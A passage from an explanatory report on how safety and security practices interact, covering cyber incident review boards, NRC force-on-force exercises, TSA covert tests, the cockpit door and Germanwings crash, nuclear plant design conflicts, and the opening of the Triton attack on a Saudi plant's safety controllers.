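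Two bills would give a successor a legal basis. Senator Edward Markey's bill of September 2026 would create an independent five-member board that could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The bill would also set up a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, much as Bair and Bellovin proposed.

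A House bill introduced on 18 November would put the board inside CISA. The board would have no enforcement power and could not assign legal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Barring the board from assigning liability follows aviation practice, but placing it inside CISA does not, because CISA will soon enforce incident reporting rules. A board within the agency would also find it harder to criticise the agency's mistakes. Markey's board would explicitly examine failures of regulatory oversight.

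### American reporting rules in late 2026

In the United States, defence contractors with security clearances must already report attacks to the Department of War within 72 hours, and listed companies must tell investors within four business days of deciding that an attack is material. Publishing that quickly can help attackers. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that one of its victims hadn't disclosed the attack, apparently to pressure the company to pay.

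A broader law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, keeps reports more private. Companies would report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law limits how regulators and courts can use these reports, and exempts them from public disclosure. CISA could warn other companies without naming the victim. If a company doesn't report, CISA can subpoena the information, which then loses much of this protection.

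These duties are not yet in force. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected to its scope, cost and overlap with other rules. CISA missed its target dates and held more public meetings in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) examines those meetings for hints about the final version. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rule to take effect.

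Since 9 November, CISA has asked victims who use its voluntary reporting form to describe an attacker's methods in standard terms, so that analysts can spot when apparently unrelated break-ins belong to one campaign. The FAA lacked that kind of comparison before the collision near Washington.

### What can just culture mean when somebody intended harm?

Most attacks require judging the actions of at least two people, the attacker and an employee who made the attack easier. Just culture can protect the employee without excusing the attacker. *Learning from Safety Culture to Optimise Cybersecurity Culture* (Blackett, 2025) gives the example of Colonial Pipeline, whose fuel deliveries to the American east coast stopped after a ransomware attack in 2021. The hackers got in with an employee's password, which the employee had probably used elsewhere. Punishing the employee wouldn't have corrected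 the company's failure to require a second proof of identity or to properly separate its critical networks.

Security researchers are a harder case because they may break into a system on purpose without meaning harm. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The test is therefore what somebody was trying to achieve, which is harder to prove than whether they acted deliberately.

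The protection does not cover concealment. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Federal officials were already investigating an earlier breach when the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 under an agreement that falsely said they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing that investigation and hiding a crime. The charges concerned the cover-up, though some security managers feared that the verdict would make them responsible for every breach.

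A malicious insider could also exploit a promise not to punish mistakes. Suppose a guard leaves a gate unlocked three times and reports each as an oversight. If the reporting system removes names, nobody will notice that the same guard sent all three reports. Showing the names to his manager would reveal the pattern but give honest guards a reason to keep quiet. A separate office could hold the names and release them only when a pattern suggested intent. NASA similarly passes reports of crimes to the authorities with the names attached, but a crime is easier to recognise than a suspicious run of mistakes.

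## What does a mock attack show that a safety test does not?

A safety test shows how equipment or people perform under conditions that engineers chose in advance, and each pass adds to a record they can use to estimate a failure rate. In a mock attack, people search for any way past the defences. If they find one, a real attacker could probably use it too, but the defenders learn much less from a failed search, because a more skilled attacker might still find a way through.

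### What safety tests measure

The simplest safety tests cover one component at a time. Operators of nuclear plants typically start each emergency diesel generator once a month and check that it reaches full speed within seconds. Suppose a plant's designers allow a pump to fail once in 1,000 starts, and an engineer wants to be 95 per cent confident that hers is no worse. She needs a run of successful starts so long that a pump exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of managing it:

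0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3,000 starts

At one test a month, this would take 250 years, so engineers combine the records of many similar pumps. They can combine them because a pump behaves the same way whoever tests it.

Engineers also cause faults deliberately. Aircraft makers build a ground rig with an aircraft's real hydraulics and controls, then cut off a pump while a pilot "flies" it. Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down the company's servers at random to check that viewers don't notice. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators. Before a new airliner can carry passengers, test pilots stall it in flight, and the manufacturer has to show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds. In 2006, 873 people left an Airbus A380 in 78 seconds with half the exits blocked, without knowing which exits would open.

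All of these tests depend on somebody choosing the right conditions. Boeing used a simulator to see how pilots would respond if the 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the nose down. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing hadn't reproduced the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. The crews of both aircraft that crashed had to deal with those alarms while MCAS was pushing the nose down.

### Why one success counts for so much

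Suppose there are 100 routes to a plant's reactor, and the guards can stop an intruder on 99 of them. If a tester picks routes at random, the guards will pass 99 per cent of the tests. An attacker who has studied the site will take the remaining route and succeed.

A red team tries to find that route. Its results don't show how often attacks in general would succeed, because its members choose the approach that looks most promising. But a single success shows that the plant has a gap to close, no matter how many other routes the guards can block.

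It is harder to know what to conclude when a red team fails. Suppose managers think there is an even chance that their site has a usable gap, and that the red team would find such a gap 60 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a gap exists falls from 50 per cent to:

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 per cent

If the team would find a gap only 20 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that a gap exists only to 44 per cent. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how good the red team is, which managers rarely know. They could test the team by planting a few weaknesses and counting how many it finds. However, the count may not apply to other kinds of weakness, since people who are good at finding holes in a fence may still overlook a guard who would take a bribe.

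### Mock assaults in the 1990s

In a force-on-force exercise, a team with simulated weapons attacks a nuclear site to test its guards. The NRC began leading these exercises in 1991. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the agency had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998. At 27 of the 57 (47 per cent), the mock attackers simulated destroying enough equipment to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened their security before the tests.

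Lyman is a long-standing critic of the NRC, but independent evidence suggests that the exercises were, if anything, too easy for the defenders. GAO reported in 2003 that plants had used more defenders than on a normal day, that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and that some of the weapons were rubber guns. But the NRC had chosen the scenarios to probe for weaknesses, so 47 per cent isn't the chance that a real attack would have succeeded.

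The NRC cancelled the programme in the summer of 1998, after pressure from the industry. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent that August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers did not change their decision until the dissenters went to the press. The NRC then reinstated the tests. The industry next proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. In a second dissent, Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman says that the NRC was about to adopt the proposal when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made doing so politically impossible.

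The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks to review its security programme, and relaunched them in November 2004. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to conduct security evaluations at least once every three years, instead of about once every eight as it had previously. The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable. The NRC must also mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results, "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate".

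### Who attacks, and what counts as winning?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program* describes how the exercises have worked in recent years. In the first week, inspectors tour the plant, study its defensive plan and rehearse attacks on a model of the site. They then write scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with help from serving members of the US special forces. The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed attack plan.

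In the two weeks before the mock assault, the attackers rehearse, and the plant's staff prepare the simulations and write instructions for the exercise controllers. The staff may also object to anything they consider unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. From 2027 this period will be three weeks, because outside parties asked for more time.

In the final week, the attackers go in with guns that fire blanks and laser equipment that registers hits. One group of guards fights them while the normal shift continues to protect the plant. If the attackers simulate destroying everything in the chosen target set, the NRC rates the exercise "ineffective". If the guards stop them after they destroy only part of the set, the exercise is "marginal". It can be "indeterminate" if something distorted the result, for example if the guards won by a method that wasn't in the plant's plan, since the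 plant can't count on the next shift to improvise the same way.

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 of these inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a factory that handles weapons-usable uranium. Each should have included two exercises, but bad weather cancelled two and a government shutdown cancelled a third. The remaining 33 had these outcomes, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*:

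| Outcome | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Effective | 30 |
| Marginal | 1 |
| Ineffective | 2 |
| Indeterminate | 0 |

There were eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025, an average of one a year, with none in 2020 or 2024. If the NRC inspected about 18 sites in a typical year, the failure rate was close to 6 per cent, near the bottom of Lyman's estimate of about 5 to 10 per cent a year. On either figure, plants do much better than they did in the 1990s.

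A good record at one plant is weaker evidence than a good record across many, because the NRC tests each plant's guards in only two exercises every three years. Guards with a 70 per cent chance of winning each exercise would win both about half the time.

In all eight ineffective exercises, the attackers simulated destroying everything they needed to. All eight led to "green" findings, which the NRC defines as having very low security significance. That rating seems oddly low, but NRC staff point out that time-outs and simulated explosions can skew the result, so a lost exercise doesn't prove that the plant would lose a real fight.

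The exercises can be useful even when the guards win. Inspectors saw guards at risk of shooting one another and advised plants to improve how guards move and identify targets. The background paper acknowledges that exercises still reveal weaknesses that aren't easy to see in a plant's written security plans.

### The decision to stop leading exercises

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, asked the NRC in July 2025 to stop leading exercises. In September it suggested as a fallback that the NRC set the main features of a scenario and the plant write the details. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed something close to the fallback in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). He also wanted the agency to stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective. But he recommended keeping two NRC-led exercises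 at each plant every three years, because a single one might end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack.

The commissioners went further in April 2026. They accepted the new approach to scenarios and results but approved only one NRC-led exercise per inspection (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC will also inspect one exercise that the plant runs itself. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, it will only observe one plant-run exercise. The table shows how the programme has changed.

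| | 1990s | 2004–2025 | 2026–2028 | After 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | NRC-led, about every eight years | Three NRC-led every three years, later two | One NRC-led and one plant-run every three years | One plant-run, with the NRC observing |
| Attackers | Supplied by the NRC | Industry-managed team, supervised by the NRC | The same for the NRC-led exercise | Plan due by June 2028 |
| Who writes the scenario | NRC | NRC | Plant, if it wishes, with NRC approval | Plant, with the NRC's role still to be settled |
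| Result | Attackers reach their goal or don't | Effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate | Weaknesses to correct | Weaknesses to correct |

Saving time was one reason for the change. King estimated that a force-on-force inspection nominally took 393 hours of inspectors' time, and that his version with two exercises would need at least 144 to 208. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* puts the saving across all security inspections at about half. In a 2025 order, President Trump had told the agency to cut unnecessary burdens.

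NRC officials also argue that the exercises will improve. Jeremy Groom, an acting office director at the agency, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that plant staff know their facilities better than the NRC does and can make scenarios more realistic. He said the NRC would still choose the target. He also thinks dropping the labels would end a win-or-lose mentality and let both sides focus on learning. This closely resembles the argument for reporting without punishment in aviation, and it has some force. According to King, the labels had led to disputes over how to plan the scenarios.

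Before the vote, NRC chairman Ho Nieh defended the wider cuts to security oversight. He said in E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture* that nuclear plants were among the best-protected industrial sites in the country and probably not the most attractive targets. If he is right, the exercises may be part of the reason.

### Is watching the same as testing?

Lyman told Reuters that the NRC was replacing the programme with a "dog-and-pony show, akin to a professional wrestling match". The NRC replied that moving from pass-or-fail exercises to training meant that "potential conflict of interest concerns are significantly reduced" (both quoted in Gardner, 2026).

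The NRC is right that a company has less reason to rig an exercise it can't fail. The company still has reason to prefer an easy scenario, because any weakness the exercise reveals may cost money to fix. But Congress also wanted to know whether the guards could defeat the attackers, and a training exercise without a result can't show that.

The NRC's background paper lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest in NRC-led exercises: independent attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios that the NRC writes. It says plant-run exercises have none of these. The commissioners have told staff to plan for "moving away" from attackers and equipment provided through the NRC, so at least two of the safeguards seem likely to end. The staff could add others before 2028.

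Lyman also calls the change "legally dubious" and notes that the staff hadn't offered the commissioners the option of having the NRC only observe. His objection is weaker on conflicts of interest, because the law lets the NRC decide how to limit them. The requirement that the NRC itself "shall conduct" the evaluations is harder to reconcile with watching a company conduct one, though the agency could argue that it is evaluating the exercise it watches.

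By June 2026 the NRC had eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it had created after the 2001 attacks, as UCS pointed out. Resident inspectors, who work at the plants full-time, are taking over some security inspections. King's paper says they will need limited training. Lyman thinks they are already overworked.

### Sixty-seven failures in seventy tests

Unlike nuclear exercises, covert tests at American airports resemble a real attack in that the screeners aren't supposed to know a test is happening. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

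This doesn't mean screeners miss 96 per cent of all weapons. They found more than 2,600 guns at checkpoints that year, many in the bags of travellers who said they had forgotten about them. Forgotten guns usually lie where an X-ray machine will show them, whereas testers hide weapons where they think screeners won't look. John Pistole, who ran the TSA until the end of 2014, had called such testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Few real attackers would know as much, so the tests probably overstate how often one would succeed. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and the testers evidently found some.

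The homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, quickly removed the TSA's acting head and ordered new training for screeners and fresh tests of their equipment. The agency also stopped letting some passengers use its faster lanes without background checks. Queues grew, partly because of this change and partly because the TSA had too few screeners, and many people missed flights in the spring of 2016.

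In 2017, ABC News reported that testers were still succeeding about 80 per cent of the time. The official results are classified, and the public doesn't know whether the testers used the same methods as in 2015, so the fall from 96 per cent is weak evidence that screening improved.

Finding a weakness also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. In 2015, the TSA set up a process for dealing with problems found in covert tests. GAO reported in 2019 that the process had received nine problems by September 2018 and had formally resolved none.

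### Why it is hard to keep a test honest

A mock attack can easily lose its surprise when the people responsible for the defences know about it. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that in 2003 and 2004, managers at San Francisco airport tracked undercover testers on security cameras and warned screeners that the testers were coming. In April 2006, TSA headquarters emailed airports about a possible test, describing the testers and the false identity card one of them was carrying. The TSA said the official who sent the email had feared the testers might be real attackers.

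A safety test can mislead when somebody can tailor the result to it. For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators discovered this after independent researchers measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

A mock attack on a nuclear plant can't be a complete surprise, because the guards carry loaded weapons and might shoot the mock attackers. The plant therefore knows the week of the attack and has time to prepare. Winning the exercise shows that prepared guards can stop the attack, but not how a tired shift would respond at four in the morning on a holiday.

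The attackers must also want to win. In 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute hired the security company Wackenhut to manage the mock attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at nearly half of the country's nuclear plants, so an attacker who fought well could embarrass his own employer. The NRC said its inspectors would supervise the attackers closely, and there is no public proof that any attacker held back. Even so, the arrangement gave outsiders a reason to doubt good results.

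The design basis threat already limits what the mock attackers can use. King's paper describes a scoring system, which the industry is developing, that would also cap how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario can combine. For example, scenario writers might have to choose between a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The NRC would review the system before using it. Supporters argue that some past scenarios were too complicated to simulate well, and the Department of Energy already uses a similar method. The obvious worry is that the industry is designing the limit for its own test.

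The NRC also plans to stop testing some tactics, including entry through "unattended openings", which are narrow passages through a security boundary. King says they are hard to simulate realistically and have produced unclear results, and that inspectors will assess them in other ways. That may be sensible for any one opening, but an attacker who learns that guards no longer practise defending them has a reason to use one.

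The commissioners told staff to adjust the NRC's oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly. Such a decline will be harder to detect because the NRC will no longer make the formal judgements of success and failure that it has reported to Congress each year.

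## What happens when one plant or aircraft must satisfy both?

Many measures protect against both accidents and attacks, but some reduce one danger and increase the other. After 11 September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a co-pilot used one of these doors to lock his captain out while he flew an airliner into a mountain. Nuclear plants have similar conflicts over barriers, exits and guards. Engineers can remove some of these conflicts through better design, but for the rest somebody has to decide which danger to accept.

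### What changed in aviation after 11 September

Before 2001, American airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers. Most hijackers had wanted money, publicity or a flight to another country, and needed the aircraft to land safely. Crews that obeyed and stalled usually got everybody home. The hijackers of 11 September intended to die, so cooperation only helped them. Passengers on the fourth aircraft, United 93, learned by telephone what had happened to the other three and fought back. The aircraft crashed in a field in Pennsylvania, short of its target. The old training suited past hijackings, but airlines couldn't learn from those hijackings that a new group had a different aim.

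In November 2001 Congress created the TSA, whose employees took over passenger screening from private companies that the airlines had hired. The government had 33 air marshals on September 11 and soon recruited thousands more. The FAA ordered airlines to install stronger cockpit doors by April 2003.

Congress also moved responsibility for aviation security from the FAA to the TSA, so the new security system developed separately from the safety system. According to Bieder and Pettersen Gould, airport security screeners and safety staff have different training and technology and work in completely different ways. Separate regulations and contracts divide them further. The two groups keep separate data, and security officials share theirs with far fewer people.

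Staff often have to act before anyone knows whether a problem is one of safety or security. If a fuel truck stops in the wrong place, the driver may be ill or may intend harm, and the first person to notice has to choose whom to call.

### How the cockpit door works

A strong person could kick open the old cockpit doors, but a solid door creates safety problems. If a cockpit window breaks at high altitude, air rushes out and the higher pressure in the cabin pushes against the door. If no air can get past, the structure around the door may give way. Cabin crew may also need to get in if both pilots lose consciousness. American rules require the new doors to resist bullets and withstand a blow of 300 joules, roughly that of an adult running into the door at 10 km/h, but cabin crew must still be able to get in during an emergency. The designs also let air through when the pressure changes suddenly.

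On the Airbus A320 that Germanwings flew, the lock worked like this:

1. A crew member outside types a code on a keypad, and a buzzer sounds in the cockpit. A pilot can then move a switch to "unlock".
2. If nobody answers, she types an emergency code. The buzzer sounds for 15 seconds, and the door then unlocks for five.
3. A pilot who doesn't want to let her in can move the switch to "lock", which keeps the door shut and disables the keypad for five minutes.

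The third step is there in case a hijacker forces a flight attendant to reveal the code. The mechanism can respond only to the keypad and the switch, as these three cases show.

| Who is outside | Who is inside | Keypad | Switch | What the door should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | Two unconscious pilots | Emergency code | Untouched | Open |
| Hijacker who knows the code | Pilots defending the aircraft | Emergency code | "Lock" | Stay shut |
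| Captain | Co-pilot who intends to crash | Emergency code | "Lock" | Open |

The hijacker and the captain produce the same signals but need opposite responses, so no change to the timings could get both cases right. The designers gave the final say to whoever is in the cockpit, which is sensible if an attacker is much more likely to be in the cabin.

Something like the first case happened on Helios Airways flight 522 in August 2005. The Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after leaving Cyprus, the pilots passed out, and the autopilot kept the aircraft flying for more than two hours. A flight attendant got into the cockpit only as the fuel was running out, and all 121 people on board died. Nobody knows why he took so long, so it is uncertain whether the locked door kept him out until it was too late.

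### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf had just reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The cockpit recorder picked up the door buzzer, interphone calls and then heavy blows on the door, but the co-pilot didn't respond. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

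France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2016 that the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 had planned the crash. On the outbound flight that morning, he had briefly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet while he was alone in the cockpit. He had a history of depression, and two weeks earlier a doctor had recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Neither he nor his doctors told the airline. The BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly, and noted that German doctors lacked clear rules on when public safety outweighs a patient's privacy.

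The BEA found that the strength of the door had made it impossible for anyone to get in before the crash, but it didn't recommend a different lock. Its recommendations mainly concerned pilots' health, including clearer rules for doctors, help for pilots who might lose their income, and support from colleagues. Although the crash was deliberate, these remedies come from safety culture. Like NASA's reporting system for pilots, they are meant to reduce what a pilot stands to lose by admitting a problem.

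Two earlier crashes show that an unlocked cockpit door gives the other pilot a chance to intervene but doesn't guarantee a rescue. In 1999 an EgyptAir Boeing 767 dived into the Atlantic, killing 217 people. The NTSB attributed the dive to a co-pilot who was alone at the controls, though the Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault. The captain got back into the cockpit and tried to pull up, but it was too late. In November 2013 the captain of a LAM Mozambique flight locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people.

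The LAM and Germanwings crashes killed 183 people, or about 8 a year between 2003, when the stronger doors became standard, and 2026. Some of them might have died even with an unlocked door, but the figure leaves out crashes whose causes investigators never settled. Stewart and Mueller estimate that the doors save 50 lives a year in the United States alone. That estimate would have to be about six times too high for the doors to have caused more deaths than they prevented.

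### The two-person rule and the second barrier

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advised airlines to keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would enter the cockpit, as was already normal in the United States. The attendant might not be able to overpower the remaining pilot, but could open the door for the one who had left.

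The rule also creates a security risk, because each exchange keeps the door open for longer and puts another person in the cockpit who might intend harm. In 2016 EASA let airlines drop the rule if they assessed the risk and met conditions, such as psychological evaluation of pilots and a support programme. Lufthansa and its sister airlines, including Germanwings, did so in 2017. Since February 2021, EU rules have required airlines to have pilots psychologically assessed before they fly for the airline and to give them access to support. These measures may prevent more crashes than a flight attendant in the cockpit would, but such crashes are too rare to tell.

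In the United States, officials have worried more about a hijacker who rushes the cockpit when a pilot comes out to use the toilet. Crews often block the aisle with a trolley. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to require a second barrier, which closes off the space in front of the cockpit door while it is open. Under the FAA's 2023 rule, the barrier must hold an attacker back for at least five seconds, long enough for someone to shut the door.

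The requirement applied to passenger airliners built from August 2025, but the FAA gave airlines until 31 July 2026 to comply. On that timetable, new aircraft for American airlines now need the barrier. Older aircraft don't, though in 2024 Congress told the FAA to work on extending the rule to them. The barrier makes the two-person rule less risky because an attacker is less likely to reach the open door during the exchange, but on its own it would not stop a pilot from locking a colleague out.

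### Conflicts and shared benefits at nuclear plants

The IAEA's 2010 report on the interface between safety and security lists several ways in which protection against attackers can interfere with safety.

| Security measure | Possible safety problem |
|---|---|
| Barriers that delay intruders | Firefighters arrive late, or staff can't escape |
| Closing areas during an attack | Staff can't reach equipment they need to prevent an accident |
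| Fighting positions for guards | Gunfire could hit safety equipment or cut off access to it |
| Layouts that channel attackers into a line of fire | Safety staff can't move around freely |
| Heavy bunkers around equipment | Maintenance and inspection become harder |

Safety measures can weaken security too. An exit that lets staff leave quickly may also let an intruder in quickly, and a maintenance team that switches off the power to an area may also switch off its cameras.

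Design can solve part of the problem. A door that opens only from the inside, and sounds an alarm when it does, lets staff escape a fire and keeps strangers out. It fails if an insider opens it for an attacker. As with the cockpit door, the designer has assumed that the people inside can be trusted.

Closing areas during an attack is a harder problem because the attack itself may cause an accident. Suppose saboteurs have stopped a cooling pump, and a worker has half an hour to open a valve by hand while guards are still searching the building. The fuel may overheat if the guards keep her out, but somebody may shoot her if they let her in. The IAEA says outside forces should generally consult the operator before they act on the site, and that planners should identify in advance the situations where there will be no time to ask.

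Where a conflict is unavoidable, the IAEA recommends choosing whatever minimises the overall risk to the public. That is the right aim, but without a reliable estimate of how likely an attack is, the choice will often depend on judgement.

Other features help with both safety and security. A reactor's containment building keeps radioactive material in after an accident and protects the reactor from an assault. Access controls keep both intruders and unqualified staff away from vital equipment, and their records can confirm that everyone has left in an emergency. Designers also have to ensure that a safety system still works if one set of its equipment fails. A saboteur therefore has to disable several sets, though this helps only if they are far enough apart.

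Passive systems work without pumps or switches, for example by letting water flow down from a tank. The IAEA says they avoid human error and may be harder to tamper with, though someone could still drain the tank.

### What staff do about the conflicts

Most research on safety and security together concerns design and methods of risk analysis. Bieder and Pettersen Gould found only a few field studies of how people manage both in their daily work. Two of these, one of Norwegian civil aviation by Pettersen and Bjørnskau and one of airports, found tension between safety and security. This is evidence that the conflicts occur in daily work as well as in design documents, but two studies can't show how common they are or how often they lead to harm.

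In the same book, Todd La Porte considers organisations that already manage safety and then have to add security. The editors use his chapter to ask which employees gain from the change and which face more conflict. For example, a mechanic who must pass through a checkpoint each time he fetches a tool may finish late or leave the tool beside the aircraft. This creates a new hazard for his safety manager, even though the checkpoint appears to work from his security manager's point of view.

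Safety and security managers can also clash over how to treat mistakes. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) says that safety managers often stress the right to make mistakes, so that people will report them, while security managers examine any problem a person causes for signs of an insider threat. It calls this difference superficial because both have to balance understanding against complacency. That may be true for managers, but an employee deciding whether to report a mistake needs to know whether a safety manager or a security manager will read the report.

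The same publication recommends support for staff struggling with stress, addiction, debt or the end of a relationship. Such problems can make a person careless or easier for an attacker to recruit, so support may reduce both risks. The publication also suggests letting staff move between safety and security jobs, with similar pay and chances of promotion in each.

### Joint management, regulation and exercises

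The IAEA's 2010 report recommends a single management structure at each site, responsible for both safety and security. In the valve example, this would give someone the authority to decide whether the operator goes in. The IAEA's 2024 publication warns that an organisation led mainly by one discipline may favour that discipline when allocating money and making decisions. It adds that disputes between separate departments can expose underlying problems. The investigators of the In Amenas attack, by contrast with the 2010 report, wanted security separate from safety. A reasonable compromise is to have two strong departments that report to the same senior manager, who settles their disputes.

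Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States each have one regulator for nuclear safety and security, while Australia and France have two, according to the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023). A single regulator can check its safety rules against its security rules before a plant has to obey both, but it still depends on the police and intelligence services, and its staff still specialise. Hungary also has a single regulator, but one inspector checks both safety and security only at low-risk sites, because power plants are too complex. Safety and security inspectors visit power plants together to examine computer systems and emergency response.

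Joint review of changes is narrower than either reform and probably easier to introduce. A plant that runs a new cable through a wall may leave a hole in a security barrier, and builders may leave behind machinery that an attacker could use. The 2024 publication recommends a formal process, such as a checklist that explicitly mentions security, for every change to important equipment. It also says reviewers should consider temporary weaknesses, because an attacker may be waiting for one.

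A similar review of the cockpit door might have covered the case of an attacker already inside the cockpit. That might have led European airlines to adopt the two-person rule or support pilots better before 2015. It would not have resolved the conflict, because if the captain can always open the lock, a hijacker can force the captain to open it.

Joint exercises test whether the arrangements work under pressure. In the 2010 report's example, mock intruders enter a plant and try to cause an accident, so the guards and the reactor staff have to respond together. Outside forces learn their way around a plant they may never have seen. The police can also practise preserving a crime scene while engineers try to limit a release of radiation. But according to the 2024 publication, the attack can usually cause a release only if the guards fail first. The security team may then fall short of its regulator's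 expectations, which gives it a reason to prefer an easier scenario.

### One culture or two?

The two recent IAEA publications differ on whether safety culture and security culture should merge. The 2023 report, by the IAEA's advisory groups on safety and security, recommends replacing the two separate cultures with a more integrated one. The groups argue that separation was useful while security was still gaining recognition, but that safety and security now have equal priority and the same goal of protecting people from radiation. Elsewhere they are more cautious and treat a joint culture as a possible long-term goal.

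The 2024 publication, by experts from national regulators and other authorities, says in one place that the two cultures "cannot be merged into one culture" and in another only that they need not be. It favours two cultures that support each other, because defending against deliberate acts requires different attitudes and behaviour. Canada's regulator has gone part of the way towards merging them, using "safety culture" to mean both except where it needs to distinguish them.

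Neither publication offers evidence that plants with a merged culture have fewer accidents or security failures than plants with two separate cultures. The case for merging is strongest where the same behaviour, such as questioning an unusual instruction, serves both safety and security. It is weaker for secrecy and the treatment of mistakes, where an employee can't work out what to do from a shared goal alone. The 2024 publication suggests a principle for regulators, "the same wherever possible, different wherever necessary", that would also suit operators.

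The IAEA has itself found it difficult to integrate safety and security. It publishes its safety standards and security guidance in separate series that use some terms differently. In 2009 a joint task force set out a long-term vision of merging the two series, but the agency had not done so by 2023.

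## What happens when attackers target the safety system itself?

Attackers who disable a safety system can leave a plant running without protection while its instruments look normal. A dangerous fault, whether accidental or caused by the attackers, could then lead to an explosion or a toxic release. In 2017, hackers got into the emergency shutdown controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Their software accidentally triggered a shutdown, which is the main reason anyone discovered the intrusion.

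### How engineers rate a safety system

A refinery usually has two sets of computers. The control system keeps pressures and temperatures at the right level for production. The safety instrumented system, which has its own controllers, sensors and valves, shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. If a vessel normally runs at 10 bar and might burst at 20, the safety system could close the feed valve at 15, whatever the control system is doing.

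Engineers give each of these protective functions a safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that rarely have to act, the levels are:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose the feed valve jams about once in 100 years, and nobody would notice until the next yearly test. On average, a jammed valve goes unnoticed for half a year, so the chance that it fails when needed is:

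0.01 × ½ = 0.005, or 1 in 200

That is within SIL 2. If the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years, the vessel will burst about once in 2,000 years.

This calculation covers random faults, such as wear. Systematic faults, such as programming errors, have no measurable failure rate, so the standards require more careful design, review and testing at higher levels. The rating doesn't count sabotage. A hacker who reprograms the controller can raise its chance of failure from 1 in 200 to near certainty, and the chance stays that high until somebody notices.

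*Safety Versus Security*, a 2023 conference paper on nuclear computer systems by Samuel Clements, Mike StJohn-Green and a co-author, argues that attackers can target the safety system itself. The three are replying to a claim they often hear from engineers, that a fail-safe system needs no extra security.

### The Triton attack

The plant was Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea, according to E&E News. Its safety controllers were Triconex models made by the French company Schneider Electric. Each contains three processors that vote, so one faulty processor can't stop the system from working. Voting gives little protection against an attacker who can load the same malicious program into all three.

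On a Saturday evening in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. Julian Gutmanis, who later investigated the attack, said the inquiry into this first shutdown covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019). The plant treated the shutdown as a malfunction and restarted.

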